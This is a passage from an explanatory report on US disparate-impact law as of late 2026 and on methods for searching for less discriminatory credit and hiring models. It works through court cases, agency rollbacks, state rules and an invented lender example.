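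King and Wang describe a paradox for employers. An employer must adopt an LDA if a plaintiff proves that one exists, but may reasonably fear a reverse-discrimination suit if it adopts the same procedure on its own initiative. They found no case in which an employer that disadvantaged a favoured group this way successfully defended itself by citing the Guidelines' instruction to look for alternatives. When courts have approved an employer's own less discriminatory procedure, they have typically treated it as a voluntary affirmative action plan. Such a plan must be temporary, respond to a clear imbalance in jobs with a history of segregation, and not harm other employees unnecessarily. A company that has merely found a better model may not meet those conditions.

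In *Ricci*, the leading case, New Haven gave promotion exams to its firefighters, and few Black candidates were among the top scorers. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had scored well sued, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them because of race. An employer may take such race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

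New Haven did not have a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable. A large disparity was not enough, since the city might have been able to defend the exam as job related. Its evidence that a better test existed was largely speculative, and part of its case against the exam came from a competitor of the company that designed it. The Second Circuit later explained in *United States v. Brennan* (2011) that a strong basis requires more than speculation or a fear of being sued, but less than the proof a plaintiff would need to win.

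The decision left employers considerable freedom before they give a test. The Court wrote that they may consider how to design it to provide "a fair opportunity for all individuals". But the firefighters had already taken the exam, some after spending much time and money preparing, and had reason to expect the results to count.

King and Wang base their defence of an employer's search on this difference in timing. An algorithm learns from past data, so a developer can compare models before any new applicant has a score to lose. They would even restrict training to models that select women, for example, at no less than their share of the current workforce. They argue that this is not a quota, because the minimum applies only while the developer is building the model, and the finished model might select a smaller share of women from the next group of applicants. The distinction seems weaker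 than they suggest. If new applicants resemble the people in the training data, a minimum met in training will largely carry over to them, and the employer would have little reason to impose it if it did not.

The search that Black and colleagues defend is legally safer because it uses group membership only to test models after training, never as an input to a decision. They agree that explicit racial quotas would be unlawful. They regard methods that use group membership in training as legally less certain, although those methods may find good models more efficiently.

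King and Wang also argue that an LDA supplies its own strong basis in evidence, because an employer that knows of an equally good model with a smaller disparity and keeps the old one anyway has good reason to expect to lose in court. Their own finding that no plaintiff had ever won that way weakens this argument. A candidate model measured on thousands of applicants would be much better evidence than New Haven had, but the employer would have that evidence only at the end of its search. The argument could therefore justify adopting the model, but the employer would have to rely on timing to justify starting the search.

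For the invented lender, the answer could depend on timing. If it compares the two models on the 4,000 past applicants and uses the candidate model for later applications, it is redesigning its process for the future. If it scores this month's applicants, sees a gap it dislikes and rescores them with the candidate model before sending decisions, it comes much closer to what New Haven did. Loan applicants have not studied for an exam, so their expectations are weaker than the firefighters' were, but the lender would still be discarding results because of the racial pattern in them.

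### The 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority found that race had determined the outcome for some applicants, and it objected to judging people by their ancestry. Black and colleagues argue that choosing among models is different. If a model does not take race as an input, two applicants who differ only in race get the same score, so no individual decision depends on the applicant's race.

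Black and colleagues add that developers compare models on the records of past applicants, so a lender running such a test has no provisional decisions to reverse. The universities in the admissions case, by contrast, had monitored the racial makeup of a tentatively admitted class, when race could still turn a provisional acceptance into a rejection. Black and colleagues also argue that the admissions ruling left intact an older distinction between classifying individuals by race and pursuing a racial goal by neutral means. In 2007, for instance, Justice Kennedy accepted that a school district could consider racial integration when choosing where to build a school.

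Their remaining point, that the ruling rests on the Constitution and so does not directly govern private companies, is less reassuring. Harvard is also private, and the Court applied the constitutional standard to it through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers institutions that receive federal money. A legal duty to search would also be government action, so a court could review its constitutionality even if it had no objection to a private lender searching voluntarily. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel raised constitutional objections to disparate-impact liability itself.

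Black and colleagues' reply also depends on the models being equally accurate. If several models predict repayment equally well, none of them is the correct one, and a rejected applicant cannot say that the lender passed over a better model because of race. The reply is harder to defend when the difference in accuracy is larger. The invented lender's candidate leads to four more unpaid loans than the deployed model, so an applicant from group A who is rejected under the candidate could argue that the lender chose a worse model because of race. To answer, the lender would need evidence that the loss is too small to matter, and a plaintiff who proposed the same candidate at step three would need much the same evidence.

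## Who can enforce the test as of December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, and several have repealed the rules they relied on. But Congress has not amended the statutes, so applicants can still sue under most of them. States can also still enforce their own laws. The remaining claims vary by type of decision.

| Decision | Federal statute | Federal agencies | Private suits |
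|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Title VII contains the three-step test | The EEOC told staff in 2025 to close disparate-impact charges | Open |
| Jobs, by age | The age discrimination statute covers disparate impact, but with no third step | Same as above | Open, though two appeals courts exclude job applicants |
| Housing and home loans | The Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, as the Supreme Court held in 2015 | HUD has proposed to repeal its rule | Open |
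| Other credit | The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact | The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission say it does not | Uncertain |
| Programmes that receive federal money | Title VI covers only intentional discrimination | Several departments have repealed their disparate-impact rules | Closed since 2001 |

### The federal agencies

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could and to give low priority to enforcing it. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so this one most affected claims that rested only on agency rules.

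The clearest example is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court reads Title VI itself to cover only intentional discrimination, and it held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue under the disparate-impact rules that agencies had added. That left enforcement to the agencies, so once an agency repeals its rule, nobody can bring a disparate-impact claim under it. The Justice Department repealed its rule in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*,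 2026).

Repeal would matter less in housing. On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting the regulation that sets out its version of the test. But as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out, HUD does not say that disparate-impact claims are invalid. It would leave the interpretation of the Fair Housing Act to the courts. The repeal was still a proposal when HUD issued a supplement that would also remove its Title VI rules.

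The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gave up disparate-impact claims "in any context" on August 7, 2026. It now believes it never had the authority to bring them, according to its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the agency also reviewed its past cases and loosened the compliance obligations in three settlements from the Biden administration. The FTC will still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination. Its policy statement does not override state law. The statement also does not bind the FTC or the public, so a later commission could reverse it.

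The FTC also objects to the statistics in these cases. It criticizes a method that infers race from a person's surname and address, which analysts use when a lender has no record of applicants' race. The criticism has some merit, because errors in the inferred race carry over into the measured gap. But the FTC also lists Fisher's exact test among its "suspect methodologies". The test is a textbook way to check whether chance could explain a difference between two groups, and it works even in small samples. If courts distrusted it, plaintiffs would have trouble proving any disparity.

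### Credit after the change to Regulation B

The CFPB has gone further than HUD by writing its new position into a regulation. Its final rule, published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. The effects test was the regulation's name for disparate-impact liability and had been there since 1977.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, compares the regulation's old and new commentary. The old commentary contained its own version of the LDA test, based on whether the lender's business need could reasonably be "achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Under the new commentary, a lender may use neutral criteria whatever their effect, unless it designs or applies them as proxies, intending to help or harm a protected group.

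A court that hears a borrower's disparate-impact claim must interpret the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for itself rather than defer to the agency's reading in the rule. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

On June 12, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued against such claims in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The office compares the Act with three statutes in which the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability without an explicit provision for it. Each has a catch-all phrase about consequences. Title VII, as it stood in 1971, and the age discrimination statute forbid employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee because of a protected characteristic, and the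 Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and forbids a creditor only to "discriminate against" an applicant on a protected basis, which the office reads as requiring intent.

NCLC answers that the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in similar language in *Griggs*, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Committee reports from the 1970s do refer to the employment cases. Eight federal bodies, including the Justice Department and the FTC, agreed in 1994 that the Act covers disparate impact, and Congress has amended it several times without objecting.

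The government has the better argument on the text alone, because the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision gave substantial weight to those catch-all phrases. NCLC has the stronger argument on the history. The Office of Legal Counsel concedes that some lower courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, and that in 2018 it informally advised the CFPB that this reading was reasonable. It explains the change by saying it was asked then only for a reasonable reading and is now asked for the best one. A court that cares mainly about text would probably rule for the lender.

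Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the 32-day comment period was too short, and that the CFPB's acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in Boston (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is one of the groups representing them.

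A win for the plaintiffs would have limited benefits for borrowers. It would restore the old wording of Regulation B, but after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to follow that wording either. The Act also protects a creditor that relies in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so a lender might escape liability for decisions it made while the rule was in force.

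The invented lender makes personal loans, so most of its rejected applicants would have to rely on the disputed reading of the credit statute or on state law. An applicant who wanted the money to repair a house might also be able to rely on the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans for improving or maintaining a home as well as mortgages.

### The Office of Legal Counsel on Title VII

Title VII is harder for an agency to reinterpret because Congress wrote the three steps into it. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that the statute contains the steps but reads each one in the employer's favour. It argues that disparate-impact liability would otherwise pressure employers to make decisions by race, which the Constitution bars the government from encouraging.

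At step one, the plaintiff would have to identify a specific practice and allege facts in the first court filing that make it plausible that this practice caused the disparity. Rejected applicants rarely know which model scored them or how other groups did, so many suits could end before the plaintiff sees any data. Plaintiffs who got past that point would be in a stronger position, because an expert can rerun a model and trace a disparity to its scores.

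At step two, business necessity, an employer would need to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The Office would presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job related. Only practices with no plausible connection to the job could lead to liability. Nearly any hiring model that predicts something about performance would pass. The argument for a duty to search would fail because it rests on a demanding reading of "necessary".

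At step three, the Office requires an "equally effective" alternative. It finds further support in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights decision in which the Supreme Court required challengers to offer an electoral map that served the state's legitimate aims "just as well".

The Office also objects to the studies that the Uniform Guidelines expect of an employer whose test has a disparate impact. It counts 34 items that the Guidelines treat as essential to document in a study comparing test scores with job performance, and considers this far more than Title VII demands.

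The Office writes that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, that would cover an employer that adopts a candidate model from an LDA search because that model's gap is smaller, which would sharpen the paradox that King and Wang describe.

The opinion is most vulnerable on business necessity. Under the Office's presumption, Duke Power would probably have won *Griggs*. The Office replies that the company's record of segregation suggested intentional discrimination, although the Supreme Court did not rely on that record. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which puts the burden of proving business necessity on the employer. Congress declared in the Act that it was codifying business necessity as the Court had understood it before *Wards Cove*.

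On the other hand, the Supreme Court may be moving towards the Office's view and might one day adopt it. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing decision, it warned that disparate-impact liability without limits could push organisations towards racial quotas. In *Callais*, it held that the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office wants the same approach for Title VII. Lower courts need not follow the Office's opinion, but a defendant can now cite it.

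Federal agencies treat the Office's opinions as binding. The chair of the EEOC had asked for this one and welcomed it, according to the Justice Department. The Guidelines were still in effect when the Office wrote the opinion, and the opinion did not repeal them, so the agencies must act separately to withdraw them. The opinion does not address age discrimination, because the Constitution gives age much less protection than race.

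### Private suits

An applicant who wants to sue under Title VII must first file a charge with the EEOC. The agency need not support the claim, and when it closes the charge, it issues a notice that allows the applicant to go to court. Applicants can therefore still sue despite the EEOC's decision to stop pursuing these cases, but they no longer have the help of its investigators and must find the money and data that the agency could once have supplied.

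*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, is the best-known private challenge to an automated hiring system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software and received no offers. He sued Workday, the developer, rather than the employers. In July 2024 the court allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated some of their applicant screening to it. This theory could make it easier for plaintiffs to get information about the model.

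In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim, without deciding whether the software discriminates. The LDA test does not apply to that claim. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer can defend a practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful practice was available. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. If the court ever considers whether a less discriminatory model was available, it will be under Mobley's Title VII race claim.

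Housing and mortgage applicants can rely on *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A plaintiff must trace the disparity to the defendant's policy, and the defendant has some leeway to explain what valid interest the policy serves.

If HUD repeals its rule, the courts will also have to decide who bears the burden of proof on less discriminatory alternatives. Before 2013, two appeals courts placed it on defendants, and plaintiffs in those circuits could argue that those decisions apply again. Defendants would cite a sentence in *Inclusive Communities* that requires a court to find that the plaintiff has shown an available alternative before the court rejects a business justification.

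### State law

States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the federal agencies do. Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, according to NCLC, though not all of them clearly cover disparate impact. Some states have taken a firmer position since the federal retreat began. Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

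New Jersey has one of the most detailed rules, the Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in force since December 15, 2025. Individuals and state officials can bring cases under it. In employment cases the plaintiff must show that an LDA exists, but in housing and home lending cases the defendant must show that none does. Trade groups warned that this would increase litigation. The Division replied that state law has a "clear precedent" for treating housing differently, according to the National Apartment Association's *New Jersey Codifies Disparate Impact*.

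A defendant can meet this burden by identifying the options it considered and explaining how and why it chose the one it did. In practice, that comes close to a duty to search for alternatives. A New Jersey mortgage lender that had compared several models and kept the results could present them as evidence, but it would have very little to present if it had considered only its current model. The rule requires non-speculative evidence but does not specify how many options a defendant must consider or how to measure them.

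The Division also settled, for New Jersey, how effective an alternative must be, a question that has divided the federal courts. Its draft required an alternative to be "equally effective". The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey objected that this could place an inappropriately heavy burden on plaintiffs, according to the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *DCR Disparate Impact Discrimination Rules* (2025), and the Division dropped the phrase. An alternative now has only to achieve the same interest. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025) calls the omission notable, and the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) describes it as a source of concern for the organisations the rule covers. The invented lender's candidate model, with its four extra unpaid loans, would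 have a much better chance under this wording than under the federal government's.

Several other provisions matter for automated decisions:

- An organisation that relies on a vendor's system must take reasonable steps to ensure that the system complies with the rule.
- The Division warns that a hiring tool may have a disparate impact if nobody has adequately tested it before use.
- A plaintiff can challenge a policy that an organisation has approved or announced but not yet put into effect. Options still under internal discussion are exempt, so a lender can compare candidate models without exposing each of them to a lawsuit.
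- The rule adopts the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978 for employee selection. New Jersey thus has its own version of their instruction to make a reasonable effort to find alternatives, which should survive even if the federal agencies withdraw the original.

The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on September 3, 2026 to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association objects that lenders must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, and that plaintiffs can use national or census figures without showing that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It says the surest way to avoid liability is to take race into account, which federal law forbids. It argues that the rule therefore violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides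 the rule.

The second claim looks hard to win. The Fair Housing Act overrides state laws that require or permit housing discrimination, but a lender can look for a less discriminatory model without using race to decide any application. The constitutional claim is more serious and closely resembles the argument the Office of Legal Counsel made about Title VII. If the courts accept it, other states' rules will be at risk too.

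California and Illinois have rules on automated hiring. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. A court can consider how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. The state's employment rules also recognise less discriminatory alternatives, but only those that serve the employer's purpose equally well, a stricter standard than New Jersey's. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on employees. That provision doesn't mention alternatives or testing.

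State attorneys general can also bring cases. On September 17, 2026, fourteen of them issued guidance affirming that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

Massachusetts had already brought such a case. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model had used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to test its models in future. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the failure to test was itself unlawful.

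## Why better alternatives exist and how they are found

Model multiplicity exists because models make mistakes, and two models can make the same number of mistakes on different people. If one model's mistakes fall more evenly across two groups, it can have a smaller selection-rate gap at the same accuracy. The size of the reduction varies from case to case.

### The same number of errors on different people

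Suppose ten people from group A and ten from group B apply for loans, and six in each group would repay. Model 1 approves all six people in group A who would repay, along with two who would default. In group B, it approves four of the six who would repay and nobody else. Model 2 approves five people who would repay and one who would default in each group.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
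| Approved in group B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Selection-rate gap | 40 points | 0 points |
| Unpaid loans | 2 | 2 |
| Good borrowers refused | 2 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

A lender would do equally well with either model, since each makes 12 loans and collects on ten.

There are 4,845 ways to pick four people out of 20, so in principle 4,845 different models could make exactly four errors here. Black and colleagues base their claim that an LDA almost always exists on this kind of counting. The count is too high, because a real model uses only each applicant's recorded inputs and must give two people with identical inputs the same score. Model 2 is also easy to describe after learning who repaid, but a lender needs a model that will spread its errors that way among people whose repayment is still unknown.

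A fairer model of the same type may not exist. *Consider the Alternatives* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) describes two cases in which a model separates good and bad outcomes with a straight line. In both, a line that classifies everyone in one group correctly misclassifies half of the other group. In the first case, tilting the line equalises the error rates and reduces the total number of errors. In the second, the only obvious line with equal error rates makes far more errors, so a developer would have to collect new inputs or try a more flexible type of model.

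The possible improvement also depends on how many errors the model makes that could be redistributed. Black and colleagues accept that a very accurate model with a large gap between groups leaves little room for improvement, but point out that models used in hiring and credit are often far from accurate. They cite Amanda Coston and others, who studied a criminal risk tool and found alternatives within 1% of its accuracy whose racial disparity in selection rates was more than 10% lower.

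### Ways to search

Most searches start from the same materials. For the invented lender, these are the records of past borrowers and a procedure that turns them into a scoring model. The records include inputs such as income and existing debt, and whether each borrower repaid. The developer changes one element to get another model or decision rule, then measures its performance and its gap on records held back from training.

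| Method | What the developer changes | What comes out | Where group membership comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The random seed or the training settings | Many models from the same data | Only in choosing among finished models |
| Dropping or replacing inputs | The information the model receives | One model for each set of inputs | Only in choosing among finished models |
| Changing the predicted outcome | The definition of a good or bad result | A model that predicts something slightly different | Only in choosing among finished models |
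| Reweighting data | How much each past record counts | A model trained on rebalanced records | Usually in training |
| Fairness penalty or constraint | The goal of training | One model for each penalty or limit | In training |
| Moving the cutoff | The score an applicant needs | The same scores but different decisions | Only in choosing the cutoff, if everyone faces the same one |

The last column matters because of the disparate-treatment objection, which is stronger against the methods that use group membership in training.

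Developers can produce alternative models by retraining, because training usually involves chance. The software may learn from a random subset of the records or process them in a random order (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*). Changing the seed, the number that fixes these random choices, therefore gives a slightly different model. Developers can also vary settings, such as the number of decision trees in a model that combines many of them. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls tuning a single type of model a "vertical" search and proposes adding a "horizontal" search that compares different types. It uses mortgage lending as its example.

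**Dropping or replacing inputs.** In a drop-one search, the developer removes each input in turn and retrains, so 20 inputs give 20 candidate models. This search can easily miss improvements because, when two inputs carry much the same information, a model retrained without one can rely more on the other. Trying every combination of inputs avoids this problem but requires more than a million models. Replacing an input sometimes works better than removing it. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which can put older applicants at a disadvantage because it ignores differences in tax rates. A lender could instead use a measure that accounts for nontaxable income being worth more than the same amount of taxable income.

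Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to underwrite consumer loans, agreed in 2020 to let an independent monitor look for less discriminatory alternatives to its model. Black and colleagues, two of whom advised a civil rights group involved in the agreement, report that the monitor tried every subset of the model's inputs and also varied the training settings. The monitor treated an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the range of statistical uncertainty around the original's. One alternative significantly reduced the approval gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants and performed within the 68% uncertainty range. Another reduced the gaps further but was only within the wider 95% range.

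Upstart replied that the alternative would reduce accuracy too much, and it declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The monitor's standard does have a weakness, because less data means more uncertainty, which widens the range and lets worse models pass. The search took almost two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the model under study.

A lender has to decide what counts as default, and changing that definition may reduce disparities. Black and colleagues suggest training separate models to predict 12, 16 and 20 weeks of non-payment and comparing their disparities. They also describe research on tax audits in which a model that predicted how much money people had failed to report selected fewer lower-income and Black taxpayers than one that predicted whether they had failed to report any. The change required no new data. However, models that predict different outcomes are harder to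 compare, since a model that is good at predicting one outcome may be bad at predicting the other. A lender would need to judge both by a common measure, such as profit.

**Reweighting data.** Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers from each group, of whom 900 in group A and 800 in group B repaid. The developer could count each repaid loan in group B as 1.0625 loans and each default as 0.75, and each repaid loan in group A as 0.944 and each default as 1.5. Both groups would then appear to repay 85% of the time, and the model would be less likely to penalise inputs that are merely more common in group B. But if the difference in repayment is real, the new weights will tend to make the model underestimate risk in group B and overestimate it in group A. If the lender trained its model on only part of its records, a safer option is to add more records from a group that the original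 sample covered poorly.

**Adding a fairness penalty or constraint.** Ordinary training minimises prediction error. With a fairness penalty, the software instead minimises

prediction error + λ × selection-rate gap,

where λ is a number the developer chooses. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it usually gives a smaller gap and more error. Training the model at several values of λ produces a range of candidates. A constraint works similarly but sets a firm limit on either the gap or the error and minimises the other.

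Adversarial debiasing is a variant that trains a second model to predict applicants' group membership from the first model's output, and penalises the first model during training when those predictions are accurate. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents this as the company's own approach, which followed early attempts that included removing inputs. With all these methods, the finished model can score applicants without data on their group membership.

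**Moving the cutoff.** Gillis and colleagues show how a lender would choose a cutoff to maximise profit. If a repaid loan earns R and an unpaid one loses L, a loan to someone with probability p of repaying has an expected profit of pR − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is above L/(L + R). If one default loses as much as three repaid loans earn, the cutoff is 75%.

Suppose the invented lender lowered its cutoff and approved another 100 applicants from group A and 160 from group B. The selection rates would rise to 65% and 53%, and the gap would fall from 15 points to 12. But if the old cutoff maximised profit and the scores are accurate, the lender would expect to lose money on the 260 extra loans. A separate cutoff for each group could close the gap completely, but individual decisions would then depend on group membership, which the 1991 Act bars for employment tests.

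### Searching every linear model

A developer who retrains a model 1,000 times and finds nothing better has not proved that nothing better exists. Gillis and colleagues designed a method that can prove it, at least for linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and approves anyone whose total reaches a fixed threshold. Their method looks for the weights that

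- minimise the disparity between groups,
- while refusing no larger a share of the people who would repay than the deployed model does (the false negative rate),
- and approving no larger a share of the people who would default (the false positive rate).

The user can allow a small tolerance on either rate. The researchers limit both rates because a limit on accuracy alone would let the alternative make more bad loans if it also made fewer wrongful refusals, and that could hurt profits.

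The software creates a variable for each applicant that equals 1 if the model misclassifies that person and 0 otherwise. It then searches the possible weights, discarding whole sets of them once it can show that none can beat the best model found so far. It tracks the smallest disparity it has found and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model within those limits. If the two are equal, the best model found is provably the least discriminatory linear model for that dataset within those limits. An earlier method by Coston and others had a similar goal, but it chose at random among several models for each decision. Gillis and colleagues object that a refused applicant could then get a loan by applying again.

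They ran 18 audits on three public datasets, two about credit and one about income. They paired each dataset with two types of deployed model and three scenarios, such as a lender that had tightened its approvals. They used 60% of each dataset to train the deployed model, 20% to search for an alternative, and the remaining 20% as a test sample, which played no part in training or choosing either model. They minimised the disparity in false negative rates between groups, though the method also works with selection rates. The groups were men and women in two datasets. In the third, from the credit-scoring company FICO, the groups were people with and without short credit files, which is not a legally protected distinction.

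The method found a less discriminatory model on the search data in all 18 audits and proved 14 of these models optimal. On the test samples, 15 of the 18 still had a smaller disparity than the deployed model. In one FICO audit, the disparity fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points on the search data and from 10.2 to 2.3 on the test sample.

The limits on errors held up much less well. In all 12 audits on the two credit datasets, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters in the test sample than the deployed model did. The share rose only slightly in the FICO audit just described, from 11.6% to 12.6%, but in the corresponding audit on a German credit dataset it rose from 34.4% to 62.3%. The German search used only 200 people and 56 inputs, so the software could find weights that suited those 200 people but worked badly on others. These experiments are good evidence that disparities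 can shrink, but much weaker evidence that they can shrink without increasing errors.

Finding no alternative is also limited evidence that none exists, as Gillis and colleagues acknowledge. The result applies only to linear models, the chosen inputs and the set of applicants tested, so a different type of model might still do better. Because the method uses group membership to set the weights, it carries the same legal risk as a fairness penalty.

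### How lenders search in practice

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people about how US financial institutions test their models for discrimination. By main role, 11 were engineers, ten worked for third parties such as vendors, seven were lawyers and seven were regulators. Many said their firms searched for a less discriminatory model when tests showed a disparate impact, but the searches varied widely. Most relied mainly on drop-one, which one engineer called "an old school method" that no longer works.

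A few participants described much larger searches, in which firms built thousands of candidates with different design choices and picked the fairest one that performed within 1 to 2% of the original. One engineer's firm set a budget for the number of alternatives, measured the disparity of each finished model and used the results to guide the next round. Its lawyers approved because no model used group membership in training. Another engineer's firm had adopted adversarial methods and found them far more effective than drop-one. At the other extreme, a lawyer said that their firm often did not test models built from ordinary credit data, partly because the firm was unsure what it would change.

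Fear of disparate-treatment claims made some searches inefficient. Many firms kept data on race and sex away from the people who built the models, and some withheld the test results too. One engineer said developers learned that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another firm gave developers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, in case they used repeated trials to infer demographic information.

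Firms also differed in how much performance they would give up, and several would accept no loss. One participant described modellers who would reject a model scoring 0.49 in favour of one scoring 0.50 on a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The same participant asked why a firm that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it cannot accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The First Circuit used much the same reasoning in *Jones*.

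A tolerance of 1 to 2% is ambiguous unless the firm specifies what it is measuring. The invented lender's candidate model has 109 unpaid loans instead of 105, which lowers the share of loans repaid from 95.0% to 94.8%, well within the tolerance, but raises the number of unpaid loans by 3.8%, well outside it. Participants' firms used several measures, including accuracy and projected losses in dollars.

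The interviews cannot show how common each practice is. Black, Bogen and colleagues did not speak to anyone from a smaller institution, and participants may have described their employers' work too favourably. The interviews also took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Participants said examinations by regulators drove this work more than the threat of lawsuits did, so some firms may have cut back since.

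### Deployers that bought their model

A deployer that buys a model usually cannot retrain it but still controls much of the decision process. It can move the cutoff or stop using an optional input, such as a personality test that an employer has added to a hiring assessment. It can also compare rival vendors' models by asking each vendor to score the same past applicants.

The invented lender could also have staff review applicants who score just below the cutoff, much like the second stage proposed in *Jones*. The reviewers would need new information, such as recent bank statements, because otherwise the review would amount to lowering the cutoff. They might also favour one group, so the lender would have to measure the gap between groups in final decisions as well as in scores.

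For most other changes the deployer depends on the vendor. Before signing a contract, it should ask for:

- the score of each applicant, rather than only a recommendation to approve or refuse, so that it can test different cutoffs
- a list of the inputs and an exact definition of the outcome the model predicts
- the other versions the vendor has built or could build, with the performance and selection-rate gap of each on the deployer's own past applicants
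- notice before the vendor changes the model, since an update can make an earlier comparison obsolete
- permission to keep the test results and show them to a regulator or court.

The vendor's averages across all its customers are a poor substitute for results on the deployer's own applicants. A model that treats two groups similarly nationwide could still produce a large gap between them for a lender whose applicants have unusual incomes or credit histories.

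The deployer can do some of the work without the vendor's cooperation. In *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun explain that an auditor using their method needs the deployed model's accuracy and disparity figures, but not the model itself or its training data. The auditor also needs records of suitable applicants, including their outcomes and group membership. A large lender may have enough records, but a small employer that hires a dozen people a year will not.

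Regulators may not be able to fill the gap. Black, Bogen and colleagues note that the fair-lending rules cover institutions that lend directly to consumers but not vendors of credit scores, so a lender may have to obtain information from the vendor by contract. Some vendors sell the search as part of the product. Zest AI's *Automating the Search for the Fairest Model* advertises an automated search that gives lenders a series of fairer models to choose from, and claims that drop-one sacrifices a lot of performance for little gain in fairness. Zest AI has an interest in that comparison, so a lender should ask to see it repeated on its own applicants before relying on it.

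## Turning the legal question into a statistical hypothesis

Before data can show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, someone has to settle five things:

- the population, or whose decisions count
- the disparity measure, such as the selection-rate gap
- the measure of business need, such as the number of unpaid loans
- the class of admissible models, or the alternatives the deployer could actually use
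- the margins, or how much performance an alternative may lose and how much of the disparity it must remove.

The federal statutes settle none of these precisely, and each can change the answer.

### The population

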